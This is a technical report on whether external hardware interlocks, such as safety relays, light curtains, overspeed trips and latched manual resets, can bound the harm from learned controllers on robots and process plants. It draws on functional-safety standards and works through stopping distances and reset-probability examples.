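# Can an external hardware interlock bound the harm from a learned controller?

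## What an interlock is and what it would have to bound

An external hardware interlock is a protective device, separate from a machine's ordinary controls, that forces the machine into a safe condition when a measured quantity crosses a fixed threshold. Presses, boilers and chemical reactors have had interlocks for generations, and engineers developed the theory behind them for controllers that followed written rules. Some machines now run on learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from written rules. Whether an interlock still limits the harm from a learned controller depends a good deal on what "limits" means.

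A robot arm on a factory floor lifts castings out of a bin and sets them in a lathe, and a neural network computes each movement from camera images and joint positions. The cameras, the computer running the network, the motor drives and the motors make up the control chain, through which the controller normally runs the machine. In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) presents the general version as a loop in which sensors feed a model of the machine and its surroundings, the controller turns the state of that model into commands for the actuators, and the resulting motion changes what the sensors pick up next. If the network misreads an image and issues a bad command, the drives execute it just as they would a good one.

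A safety relay stands beside this chain. It has its own speed sensor on the arm and its own light curtain, a row of beams across the open side of the cell. It operates two contactors, heavy switches in the supply to the motor drives. When somebody breaks a beam or the arm exceeds a set speed, the relay opens the contactors, the motors lose power and spring-loaded brakes clamp the joints. This sequence, from detecting the limit to removing the energy, is called a trip. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, by Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens (2026), divides such a safety chain into detection, evaluation and reaction. In ordinary machinery, the reaction is the loss of power.

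The clamped arm is in a safe state, a condition it can stay in without causing the harm under consideration. Stopping does not put every machine in a safe state. The humanoid that Ding and colleagues studied falls over when it loses power. Machines like that need a fallback controller, a simpler, verified controller that takes over when stopping would be unsafe. Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, describes the same idea as a back-up function built with non-AI techniques.

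A demand is an event in which the interlock must act to prevent harm. Examples are a worker reaching into the cell while the arm swings, or the network driving the arm too fast towards somebody already inside. A trip when nobody is in danger is a nuisance and does not count as a demand.

After a trip, the relay latches, meaning that it stays tripped even when the beam is clear again. OSHA's *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter the US workplace regulator wrote for its inspectors, describes an accident made possible by the lack of a latch. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a photobeam while the robot was in automatic mode, the clean sensor gave the signal to resume, and the robot struck the worker. Machinery engineers call this kind of latch a restart interlock. A person must release it with a manual reset, a separate and deliberate action that does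 not itself start the machine. SICK's *Restart interlock*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer, gives a reset pushbutton as an example.

In this report, "interlock" means the whole protective device, including the part that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) would call a trip system, and "trip" means one activation of it. HSE uses "interlock" more narrowly. In *Control systems*, HSE guidance for major-hazard plants, a trip detects when the plant passes a safe limit and returns it to a safe state, and it should not reset itself unless the designer can justify that. An interlock blocks a control action that might start a hazard, and by its nature it resets itself. A lock that keeps a lathe door shut while the spindle turns would be an interlock in HSE's sense, since it releases the door automatically once the spindle stops.

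### What learned machines carry today

Not all published robots match this picture. *Learning to Assemble the Soma Cube with Legal-Action Masked DQN* (2025) describes a real robot arm that solves a block puzzle under a learned policy. The arm has a physical button that disconnects power, a software stop, a voice command, and an automatic stop when the external force exceeds 5 newtons. The paper describes only the button as disconnecting power, and a person has to press it. This emergency stop is useful, but it is not an interlock in the sense above because no measured limit triggers it.

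*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory deployment with an automatic zone monitor. The monitor stops the robot if more than 0.1% of the zone around its workspace appears occupied, and slows it to 70% of normal speed if only the surrounding strip does. A neural network judges occupancy from three-dimensional sensor data. The developers call the monitor a research prototype and do not claim certification for it. That seems right, because although a monitor like this may work well, the protective device is then subject to learned errors too.

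*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of networks that turn images and verbal instructions directly into robot motion, warns that a misread instruction could send an industrial arm into an operator's workspace. It concludes that such models must work alongside certified safety mechanisms and emergency-stop systems. The ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469 (2024) also covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls.

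### Random failures and systematic faults

A contactor can weld shut after enough switching. Nobody can predict when a particular contactor will do so, but its maker can test a large batch and report how often it happens. This is a random hardware failure, which IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety-related control systems, defines as a failure that occurs at a random time and results from degradation in the hardware (Lundteigen and Rausand, *Failures and Failure Classification*). Engineers can often treat the failure rate as constant through the middle of a component's life, after early defects have shown up and before it wears out.

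A systematic fault is a design or specification error that produces the same failure whenever its triggering condition recurs. The entry *systematic failure* (2014) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines the resulting failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacturing process, procedures, documentation or the like. Replacing the part with another of the same design does not remove the fault. According to a note in IEC 61508, reproduced in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, engineers can quantify failures from random hardware faults with reasonable accuracy, but not systematic ones, because they cannot easily predict the events that lead to them.

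The arm's network does not wear out. If it mistakes a grey sleeve for a casting in low afternoon light, it will tend to do so again in the same light, and so will a copy of it in another factory. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that software failures in general are systematic, and that reliability techniques built around random part failures suit machine-learning models even less well than they suit ordinary software. A programmer's mistake sits in a line of code that somebody can in principle find, whereas a learned algorithm inherits the imperfections of its data and of the statistical assumptions behind it, according to the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024). Some safety analysts already separate a learned component's errors from random hardware failures. In a fault tree for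 a camera-based emergency braking system, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) enters these errors as insufficient performance.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an accident of this kind, in which nothing had broken. A driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street because its perception software misclassified the situation and its planning software began to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

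When a policy drops one casting in a hundred during testing, that rate mostly reflects how often the test contained situations that the network handles badly. A different mix of castings would change the rate even if the network stayed the same, so the rate doesn't show that the policy fails at random, as a contactor does. Some policies do draw their actions partly at random, and Khlaaf herself calls machine-learning models non-deterministic, so the word "deterministic" in the IEC definition fits them a little loosely. The rest of the definition fits well, because the tendency to err lies in the trained network and only retraining or redesign removes it. The errors are therefore correlated, meaning that they occur together, or repeat, more often than independent errors would.

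The relay can have systematic faults too. A technician may set the speed limit too high, or a designer may put the sensor on the wrong joint. A common-cause failure, such as the loss of a power supply shared by the controller and the relay, can also defeat several supposedly separate components at once. The case for the relay is that its logic is small enough for people to check thoroughly, but this doesn't make it immune to faults.

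### How engineers rate an interlock

The relay on the arm may sit idle for months. If a contactor welds shut during that time, nobody notices until the interlock is tested or needed. The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that the interlock does not act correctly when needed. For comparison, HSE's figure for a human operator who must respond to an alarm is about one failure in ten demands, or one in a hundred where the designers have taken exceptional care.

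PFD suits an interlock that is rarely needed, which HSE takes to mean no more than one demand a year. For more frequent demands, engineers use the dangerous failure rate, which is how often, per hour or per year, the interlock enters a condition in which it would not act on a demand. As an example of good industrial equipment, Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency-stop chain with a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous running. The two contactors contribute 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ of that rate. The rate is calculated from component data and a model of the circuit, and it covers random hardware failures. The calculation under a parallel standard gives 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the same chain.

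Safety integrity levels (SILs) sort these numbers into four levels, with SIL 4 the most demanding. For hardware, each level corresponds to a range of PFD or dangerous failure rate, together with rules about redundancy and self-testing. For software, IEC 61508 instead prescribes development methods, which are stricter at each higher level. Ladkin points out that the standard's techniques do not handle "black box" software whose inner workings are hard to analyze, so the scheme does not cover a learned controller. He adds that statistical testing might fill the gap in theory, but its use for safety software is controversial.

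HSE already bars a plant operator from claiming that a control system outside the safety regime has a dangerous failure less than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years. When estimating risk, the operator must count the system's failure as a possible cause of an accident and may not count the system as a protection. So the relay can have a SIL even if the arm's network does not. Even a claim of one dangerous failure in eleven years needs evidence, and HSE asks for operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data. A newly trained policy may have none of these. In its guidance, HSE describes direct control of a process by a learning system as novel and asks for a separate assessment of the risks.

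### Three things "bound" can mean

If the relay works properly, the claim that it bounds the harm from the network could mean that it caps the severity of one event. Suppose a person is in the cell and the relay trips when the arm passes 250 millimetres per second, the maximum speed OSHA gives for when a worker is teaching a robot its movements. The arm can then hit that person at 250 millimetres per second plus whatever speed the motors can add before the contactors open and the brakes engage. That addition depends on the motors, the load and the delay, and the most the network can do to increase it is command full power at the worst moment. A severity cap therefore looks like the best candidate for a bound that holds whatever the controller does, provided the engineer calculated it from what the drives can physically do and not from how the policy usually behaves. However, it covers only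 harm that depends on the quantity the relay measures. An arm moving at 100 millimetres per second can still press a hot casting against someone's hand. HSE raises a similar concern about chemical plants, where a controller can mix reagents in the wrong amounts during an otherwise normal sequence, and asks for protection against this other than the control system.

The claim could also mean that the interlock caps how often one machine causes harm, and the controller has much more influence over this. Harm occurs when a demand arises while the interlock is in a failed state, so its frequency depends on both the demand rate and the PFD. With one demand a year and a PFD of one in a thousand, the arm hurts someone about once in a thousand years. If a software update raises the rate to one demand a week, the arm hurts someone about once in twenty years, even though the relay hasn't changed. (At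 that rate, HSE would class the relay as a high-demand device, and the PFD would no longer be the right measure.) HSE asks that control system failures not place demands on the protection at a rate its designers did not anticipate, which may be the hardest condition for a learned controller to meet.

Bounding the harm could also mean capping how many machines cause harm at once. Suppose a thousand robot arms run the same network, and a new supplier delivers castings in shiny wrapping that the network misreads, so that all thousand relays have to stop their arms on the same morning. If the relays fail independently, each with a chance of one in a thousand, the expected number of unprotected arms is one, and the chance of ten or more is around one in ten million. If every relay left the factory with the same wrong speed limit, all thousand arms could be unprotected. The network's errors are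 correlated in both cases, but the relay failures are correlated only in the second.

An interlock can be built independently of the controller, but the amount of harm can still depend on the controller, which can affect how many times interlocks have to act and on how many machines at once. Writers on automatic protection often state its independence from the controller in general terms. In work on run-time assurance, where a monitor overrides a controller's unsafe commands, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the safety mechanism as decoupled from the primary controller, and *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes it as agnostic to whether that controller is a person, a conventional design or a neural network. An external relay separates the two further because it is different hardware.

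The question is which of these caps (on the severity of one event, the frequency of harm from one machine, and the number of machines causing harm at once) hold whatever the controller does, and under what conditions. That has to include the case where every copy of the controller sends the worst possible command at the worst moment on the same day, and sends it again after every reset.

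## How a trip detects a limit and removes energy in time

A worker walks into the robot cell while the arm is swinging a casting towards the lathe. Her leg blocks one of the light curtain's beams, and the receiver switches off its output. The safety relay then cuts the current to the coils of the two contactors, springs push the contacts apart, and the arm stops.

Trips on other machines follow the same sequence. A sensor measures something, logic compares the measurement with a limit, and a final element acts on the machine. The final element is usually a contactor and a brake on a robot, and a valve in a chemical plant.

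A fault in any of these parts can defeat the trip. HSE advises engineers to measure the dangerous quantity as directly as possible. It gives the example of an indirect gauge that infers a liquid's level from back pressure, and so reads wrongly when a temperature change alters the liquid's density. The logic commonly uses three sensors and trips when any two show that the limit has been reached, so one broken sensor can neither block nor cause a trip. HSE describes the actuators in the final element as frequently the least reliable part of the process, and warns that a valve built to regulate a flow may not be able to shut it off. It also prefers the trip signal to act directly on the final contactor rather than through a programmable motor drive. On the robot arm, another reason to bypass the drive is that it takes its commands from the learned policy.

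Engineers wire most trips so that loss of power causes the stop. While the cell is empty, current flows through the contactor coils and holds the contacts closed against their springs. A cut cable, a loose terminal or a blown fuse interrupts that current and stops the arm, just as a person in the beams would. A valve can work the same way, with air pressure holding it open and a spring closing it when the air fails. Analogue sensors often signal with a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, so zero current means a broken wire rather than a low measurement.

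This wiring turns many dangerous faults into nuisance trips. It doesn't protect against a contactor that has welded shut, which is one reason to use two in series. It also doesn't suit a trip that must add something to the process, such as emergency cooling, because that trip needs a power or water supply that still works in the emergency.

### Stop categories

Cutting the power immediately is not always the best way to stop a machine. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three stop categories. (IEC (2026) lists the 2016 edition with a 2021 amendment.) In Schneider Electric's summary, a category 0 stop removes power from the actuators immediately, while a category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to rest and then removes the power. In a category 2 stop, the drives keep their power even after the robot has stopped, according to Universal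 Robots' *Stop Categories*.

Robot arms from Universal Robots use all three stop categories. If the arm exceeds a safety limit or the safety system has a fault, the arm makes a category 0 stop. The company's *Glossary* warns that the arm may then leave its programmed path, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. The emergency stop is category 1. The company lists the safeguard stop as category 2, in which the arm stands still under monitoring with its drives powered.

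An arm that leaves its path may hit a fixture, and a gripper that needs power may drop its casting. A category 1 stop avoids both, but it relies on the drives to brake the arm. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page from the manual for ABB's IRC5 robot controller, describes a category 1 stop in which the servos stop the arm and the drive units lose power after about one second. If the servos did nothing during that second, an arm moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel another 1.5 metres before the power went off. This risk should be taken seriously, since Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, a help page for its drives, describes the controlled part of a category 1 stop as not safety-relevant.

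Category 0 is therefore the easiest to use in a bound that has to hold whatever the controller does. With category 1, a cautious engineer would assume no braking before the power goes off, unless a separate safety device checks that the arm is slowing down. Category 2 needs a monitor that cuts the power if the arm starts to move again, because the drives can still execute a command.

### The time budget

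Detection, logic and stopping all have to finish before the worker reaches the arm. ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, turns this requirement into a distance. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current third edition, defines the separation distance as the minimum distance between the protective device and the hazard zone that prevents a person from reaching the hazard before the dangerous motion has ended. The familiar formula from the previous edition is

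S = K × T + C

where K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the overall response time, and C allows for how far a hand can get through the curtain before the beams detect it. Walking speed is K = 1600 mm/s. If T = 0.5 s and C = 0, then S = 800 mm, so the curtain has to stand at least 800 mm from the hazard zone.

The 2024 edition replaces C with two terms, as Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, explains:

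S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z

D_DS is the reaching distance, and Z covers factors such as measurement uncertainty and loss of braking torque. If both are zero, the distance is still 800 mm. For a reaching hand, K is 2000 mm/s, which gives 1000 mm. But when the result exceeds 500 mm, the engineer may recalculate with K at 1600 mm/s, as long as the distance does not fall below 500 mm. This gives 800 mm again.

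T is the sum of the safety devices' response time, the time the machine takes to stop, and a tolerance. An engineer who measures T must use the highest of ten readings. A filter that smooths a noisy sensor signal may add a tenth of a second, which at walking speed moves the curtain back by 160 mm. The acceptable delay depends on the physical process, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) say of robots generally in *Physical AI*. For a radiation beam, even the 0.3 seconds before shutoff on the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine could be too long.

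The distance calculation in ISO 13855 also does not consider running, jumping or falling. Somebody running at 3 metres per second covers 800 mm in about 0.27 seconds, so if the arm needs 0.5 seconds to stop, they reach it while it is still moving. The standard excludes hazards such as ejected material, heat and fumes, so a correctly placed curtain cannot be relied on to protect against a casting that flies out of the gripper.

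On a process plant, the time budget comes from the gap between the trip setting and the dangerous value. If a reactor heats up by 1°C per second and the trip takes ten seconds to take effect, the setting must be at least 10°C below the dangerous temperature. If the controller can make the reactor heat up twice as fast, the gap must be at least 20°C.

People who evaluate software guardrails for robots have faced the same problem. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, proposes two measures: the rate at which a guardrail intervenes against unsafe actions, and the rate at which it does so before the action is physically committed. Suppose a guardrail intervenes against 98 of 100 unsafe actions, but 10 of those interventions come too late. The first rate is 98% and the second is 88%, and only the second is of much use for estimating harm.

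### Why the controller's speed matters

The response time T is not a fixed property of the arm, because a fast arm takes longer to stop than a slow one. Suppose that the arm is moving at speed v, that a time t passes before the brakes take hold, and that they then slow the arm at a constant rate a. The arm travels v·t during the delay and v²/2a during braking, so

stopping distance = v·t + v²/2a

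With a delay t of 0.1 s and a deceleration a of 5 m/s², an arm moving at 1.5 m/s travels 0.15 m before braking and 0.225 m while braking, or 0.375 m in all. At 3 m/s it travels 0.3 m before braking and 0.9 m while braking, or 1.2 m in all. Doubling the speed more than triples the stopping distance and quadruples the kinetic energy the arm would bring to a collision.

The curtain also has to be farther away when the arm moves faster. The arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop from 1.5 m/s and 0.7 seconds from 3 m/s, delay included, so for a person approaching at walking speed, the separation distance rises from 640 mm to 1120 mm. If an engineer measured T while the policy was running the arm at 1.5 m/s, and a retrained policy then ran it at 3 m/s, the curtain would be almost half a metre too close, even though nothing in the interlock had changed or failed. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance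 at Emergency Stop* gives figures for its robots at 33%, 66% and 100% of speed and of maximum payload. The 100% figures are the right ones for a learned controller unless something outside the policy enforces a lower speed.

Even this calculation is a little optimistic, because it assumes that the arm holds its speed during the delay, when the policy could be commanding full acceleration. If the motors can add 5 m/s² for that tenth of a second, an arm moving at 3 m/s reaches 3.5 m/s and needs 1.55 m to stop. For a machine that can move towards the person, the 2024 edition of ISO 13855 adds a term for the hazard's own movement, and Pilz's version of that term includes the machine's potential acceleration.

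Yang and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is approaching at 1 m/s. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², and they allow 0.33 m for reach and position errors. The required separation is 1.90 m. If the robot were moving at 2 m/s, with everything else unchanged, their formula would give 3.65 m.

A trip limits how severe an event can be only if something else limits the speed, force or stored energy present when the trip begins. The light curtain cannot do this by itself, but the relay's overspeed trip can if the engineer positions the curtain for that speed limit and allows for acceleration during the delay. Without an overspeed trip, the engineer has to calculate from the drives' top speed.

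Some robots enforce a stopping distance directly. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* describes limits on stopping time and stopping distance that continually reduce the arm's speed so that it can always stop within them. It also describes separate limits on momentum and power. With a stopping limit, the engineer no longer has to assume how fast the policy will move the arm. The limit still depends on the safety system correctly predicting how quickly the arm will slow down, and a heavier casting than expected could make that prediction wrong.

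### Limits that need no detection

A steel block can prevent a joint from turning past a set angle. This mechanical stop has no sensor, logic or response time, and it works the same way whatever the policy commands. But it has to absorb the energy of the arm hitting it, so the designer must size it for the highest speed and heaviest load.

A torque limiter is a coupling that slips when the torque passes a set value. It caps how hard the motor can push, so it helps a good deal when an arm is slowly crushing someone against a wall. It helps less in a fast collision, because the part of the arm beyond the coupling keeps its momentum.

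On a pressure vessel, a spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure is high enough to lift it. HSE mentions relief valves as a different technology that can guard against common-cause failures in electronic protection. The valve must be large enough for the fastest pressure rise the process can produce, including any caused by the worst mixture the controller could make. Passive devices can also fail, for example when a relief valve corrodes shut, but they have fewer parts to fail and no delay for the controller to exploit.

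Force-limited robots are harder to classify. Their designers aim to keep the force and pressure of any contact with a person below the thresholds in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. OSHA lists its US adoption, TR 606, and a report on how to test such applications, TR 806. The tests need to cover the whole application because the same push does more damage through a sharp edge than through a padded surface.

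A force limit is passive if the motors are too weak to exceed the threshold and the arm is too light and slow to exceed it on impact. Universal Robots, however, lists its force limit among the arm's configurable safety functions. A limit like this has to detect the force and respond within a limited time, as any other trip does, and the arm's speed affects how hard the contact becomes during that time. A buyer can't tell from the label "force-limited" which kind of limit a robot has.

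Passive limits would be the obvious choice if they didn't also restrict useful work. A motor too weak to hurt anyone may be too weak to lift a casting. A trip can depend on circumstances, letting the arm use its full speed while the cell is empty and stopping it when somebody comes in. For the arm in the example, it is probably sensible to use both, with mechanical stops and modest motors to limit the worst case and the relay to cover the remaining hazards.

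### What a trip does not catch

Even a perfectly reliable trip responds only to the quantity it measures. In a stirred chemical reactor, the agitator helps carry heat out of the mixture. HSE points out that if the blades come off, the shaft can keep turning at normal speed, so a trip on shaft speed does not act. The cooling then gets worse, and the reaction may run away. Measuring the agitator's torque would reveal the missing blades, because a shaft without blades meets much less resistance.

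Damage can also build up slowly below the threshold. Suppose a policy drives a warehouse robot hard, always within its speed limit, and gradually wears out its brakes. Yang and colleagues apply this sort of degradation to their 1.90 m separation. When they reduce the braking from 2 to 1.2 m/s², lengthen the reaction time by 0.06 seconds and add 0.10 m for poorer sensing, the robot needs about 2.86 m. A person 2 m away is then about 0.86 m too close, but an alarm still set at 1.90 m does not go off until the person is even closer, which is too late.

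A controller may choose the wrong action without exceeding any limit. The driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco was pulling over, an ordinary manoeuvre and often the safe one, so a limit on speed or steering would have to allow it. The person's position made the manoeuvre dangerous, and a simple trip would need a sensor that detects that position.

Finally, a controller can cause harm by doing nothing. If it fails to open the cooling valve on a reactor whose contents generate their own heat, cutting power to the plant doesn't remove the heat. A temperature trip can detect the problem, but it then has to actively intervene, such as by injecting a chemical that inhibits the reaction, and some systems have no safe stop.

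Better sensors would turn some of these cases into ordinary demands. The agitator needs only a torque sensor. But an engineer has to think of the hazard first, which is harder when nobody wrote down the rules by which the controller chooses its actions. The engineer can list the valves a learned controller can open, but would struggle to list every harmful order and timing in which it might open them.

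### Counting the hazards that have a barrier

Yang and colleagues propose a measure of how far a machine's safety depends on its policy. The engineer starts from the log of hazards and takes those that the risk assessment judged intolerable. The measure, which they write as Cov_enf, is the fraction of these that have a policy-independent safety barrier:

Cov_enf = critical hazards with a policy-independent barrier ÷ all critical hazards

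A barrier is policy-independent if it does not rely on the learned policy to work. Examples include a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit, an interlock, an independently enforced limit on speed or force, and an independently evaluated safety filter.

Suppose the log for the robot cell has five critical hazards. The light curtain covers the arm striking somebody who walks in, the overspeed trip covers it moving too fast near somebody already inside, and a mechanical stop covers it swinging out through the side of the cell. The other two hazards are that the arm throws a casting, or seats one so badly that it flies out when the lathe starts. If nothing independent covers those two, the coverage is 3/5, or 60%.

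The list is probably more useful than the number, because an engineer can use it to decide what to retest after each software update. For the thrown casting and the badly seated casting, the safety argument depends on the policy, so retraining the policy can invalidate the evidence. For the other three, the evidence mainly needs rechecking when the barrier, its sensors, its timing assumptions or the operating conditions change.

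Yang and colleagues say that the measure is neither an estimate of the remaining risk nor a threshold for certification, and that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensing, timing and integrity. Coverage can also rise without the cell becoming safer. If the engineer splits the first hazard into a person walking in and a person reaching in, and the curtain covers both, coverage rises from 60% to 67%. The calculation leaves out any hazard that nobody has thought of. And a neural network that monitors the cell for people might count as a barrier if it is separate from the policy, even though it can make learned errors too.

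A software update can also make a barrier inadequate by increasing the arm's speed. A light curtain positioned for an arm moving at 1.5 m/s still counts as a full barrier after an update raises the speed to 3 m/s, even though it is now almost half a metre too close to the arm. Yang and colleagues list a change in a barrier's timing assumptions as a reason to recheck it, but somebody has to notice that the update has changed them. Recording the highest speed and load at which each barrier still works, next to its entry in the hazard log, would make that much easier to notice.

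## How a latch blocks restart until a person resets it

The worker in the robot cell picks up a dropped casting and walks out. The light curtain is clear, the brakes hold the arm, and the network is still computing movements from its camera images. If the relay reset itself when the curtain cleared, the contactors would close and the arm would carry out the network's next command. The latch prevents this by keeping the relay tripped until somebody resets it.

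The simplest latch is a relay that feeds its own coil through one of its contacts. While current flows through the coil, the contact stays closed and the current keeps flowing. When somebody breaks a beam, the current stops and a spring opens the contact, so the current can't return by itself once the beam clears. To restore it, a person has to press a button that briefly bridges the open contact. A power cut also opens the contact, so the arm doesn't start moving when power returns.

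Modern safety relays do the same thing electronically. Their behaviour amounts to a small state machine:

| State | Power to the drives | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | On | A measurement crosses its limit, or the relay detects a fault in itself. The relay trips. |
| Tripped | Off | A person resets the relay while the beams are clear and the self-checks pass. The relay is ready. |
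| Ready | Off | A separate start command sets the machine running. If a measurement crosses its limit first, the relay trips again. |

The relay cannot go directly from tripped to running. When the worker leaves the beams, the relay stays tripped, but a reset will now work. The reset only puts the relay in the ready state, in which the drives still have no power, so one mistaken press cannot start the arm moving.

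This protection can disappear if the learned controller's software also gives the start command. If the software holds its start signal on all the time, the ready state lasts only a few milliseconds, and the reset button in effect becomes a start button. The engineer can prevent this by making the relay ignore any start signal that began before the reset, and preferably by having a person give the start command. Some policies plan several movements ahead, so the software should discard any movements planned before the trip, since the cell may have changed in the meantime.

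### The rules for a manual reset

ISO 13849-1, the standard for the parts of a machine's control system that carry out safety functions, requires a protective stop to last until it is safe to restart. If the risk assessment shows that one is needed, the standard also requires a manual reset to confirm that conditions are safe.

The reset needs its own hand-operated device within the safety-related part of the control system. A touchscreen button on the robot's ordinary controller would not qualify, because a software error there could trigger a reset that nobody asked for. With a learned controller, the engineer also has to make sure that no policy output can reach the reset input.

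The reset may work only if all the safety functions and safeguards are working. Suppose one of the arm's two contactors welds shut. The other still opens and stops the arm, so nobody in the cell notices the fault. But each contactor can have an auxiliary contact that shows whether it opened, and the relay can check both before it accepts a reset. It then refuses the reset until the welded contactor is repaired. Without the check, the arm would restart with only one working contactor, and a second weld would leave it with none.

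The reset must not cause motion or any other hazard by itself. The person pressing the reset button may be looking at it while a colleague leans into the cell. A separate start command gives both of them another chance to notice the danger.

Earlier editions of EN ISO 13849-1 accepted a reset only when the person released the button. This kept a taped or jammed button from resetting the relay after every trip, because its signal stayed on. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the new edition requires a monitored change in the signal, which can be a rising edge (a press) or a falling edge (a release). Either one still prevents resets from a taped or jammed button. The falling edge seems slightly better, because a damaged cable that touches the supply voltage also produces a rising edge.

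The reset button must be outside the danger zone, in a safe position from which the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside. A light curtain detects people only while they are crossing it, so it no longer detects the worker once she has walked through and is standing beside the lathe. Her colleague at the button therefore has to be able to see her, and he could be in danger himself if the button were inside the cell.

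Where a machine hides part of the zone, the standard suggests a second button. *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely*, a page by the safety equipment manufacturer Fortress Safety, describes the usual sequence: the operator checks the hidden area, presses an acknowledgement button there, walks out, and presses the reset within a time limit. The company also suggests replacing the buttons with badge readers to confirm that the same person completed both steps. Neither version stops somebody else from slipping in behind the operator, although a short time limit makes this less likely.

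Finally, the reset must be reliable enough not to weaken the safety function it releases. A designer might want to replace the colleague's look into the cell with a neural network that checks camera images for people. According to DGUV, the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence, so the designer would have to make the safety case for the network largely without guidance from the standard.

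The 2023 edition also calls for designers to specify the conditions that permit a restart after each safety function acts. For the robot arm, these conditions could usefully include what has to change after an overspeed trip. Requiring the beams to be clear makes sense after somebody has walked in, but it doesn't address why the network drove the arm too fast.

### Process plants, reactors and burners

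ISO 13849-1 covers safety functions that a machine needs more than once a year. Chemical plants, which often need theirs less frequently, have their own standard, IEC 61511. The 2003 edition of IEC 61511, reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), requires a safety system that has put a process into a safe state to keep it there until somebody initiates a reset, unless otherwise stated in the plant's safety requirements specification.

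This clause does not require a view of the danger zone. An operator in a control room can't see into a reactor, and usually needs to know whether the temperature, pressure and contents are safe for restarting. The 2003 edition also requires a manual means of tripping the plant, such as an emergency stop button, that works independently of the safety system's logic. The clause makes no matching provision for a reset that bypasses the logic, which makes sense because an unnecessary stop usually does much less damage than an unnecessary start.

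Nuclear protection systems also require that a protective action, once started, runs to completion. If reactor power rises above its limit and then falls back while the control rods are still dropping, the rods continue all the way in. An operator then has to act deliberately to return the system to normal. Similarly, the robot arm must finish stopping even if the beam clears halfway through the stop.

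If a gas burner fails to light, its controls shut the fuel valve and stay locked out until a person resets them. Each failed attempt can leave unburnt gas in the combustion chamber. If the controls retried automatically without purging the chamber, the gas could build up until a spark lit all of it at once. Some controls do allow retries, but only if they purge the chamber first or limit the number of attempts. Repeated attempts can therefore make an eventual accident more severe as well as more likely.

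### Why errors that repeat need a latch

Suppose the arm's network misreads the glare on a shiny casting and accelerates the arm hard towards the operator's side of the cell. The overspeed trip stops the arm. If the relay resets itself after ten seconds, the glare is still there and the network is still prone to misreading it, so the arm will most likely overspeed and trip again.

By contrast, if a random disturbance such as a burst of electrical noise corrupted one speed command, the next command would probably be fine, and an automatic reset would do little harm. The two cases differ in ρ, the probability that the demand recurs after a reset. ρ might be close to 0 for the noise and close to 1 for the network, though usually not exactly 1, because the brakes may have clamped the arm in a slightly different position or the light may have changed.

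Suppose that each time a demand arises, the interlock misses it with probability p, independently of what happened before. Call the chance that the interlock misses at least one demand in the whole episode M. The interlock can miss the first demand, with probability p. Otherwise it trips, with probability 1 − p, and after the automatic reset the demand recurs with probability ρ. The situation is then the same as at the start, so

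M = p + (1 − p) × ρ × M

and solving for M gives

M = p / (1 − ρ(1 − p))

With p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.9, M is about 0.09. If the relay latches and someone removes the casting before resetting it, there is only one demand and M is 0.01. Automatic reset therefore makes the interlock about nine times as likely to fail during the episode, even though the chance of failure on each demand is the same.

Other values of ρ give a sense of how quickly this gets worse, again with p = 0.01:

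| Probability of recurrence, ρ | Average demands per episode | Chance of a miss per episode, M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 9.2 | 0.092 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |

If the demand always recurs and nobody intervenes, the interlock eventually fails to respond to one. The same thing can happen in software when a filter rejects a policy's action and the policy outputs it again. The values in the middle column also affect how an engineer rates the relay. With ρ at 0.9, one episode a year puts about nine demands a year on the interlock, which makes it high-demand equipment.

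The formula depends heavily on the misses being independent. A valve that occasionally sticks or a sensor that sometimes responds late could fit that assumption reasonably well, but a contactor that has already welded shut does not. If components that are already stuck cause all the misses, a stuck interlock misses the first demand and a working one stops the arm every time. Further demands then add nothing to the chance of a miss, so M equals p whatever the value of ρ.

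Real interlocks probably fail in both ways. Suppose an interlock has a 0.009 chance of being stuck and, if it isn't stuck, an independent 0.001 chance of missing each demand. The chance of missing any single demand is still about 0.01. With ρ = 0.9, M is about 0.019, so the automatic resets roughly double the risk instead of multiplying it by nine. An engineer who knows only the overall PFD can't tell which of these figures is closer to the truth.

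Repetition can also cause components to stick. Contactors wear each time they interrupt a heavy current, and brakes heat up each time they stop a moving arm. Fifty stops in ten minutes might damage both, and then even the part of p due to stuck components would grow during the episode.

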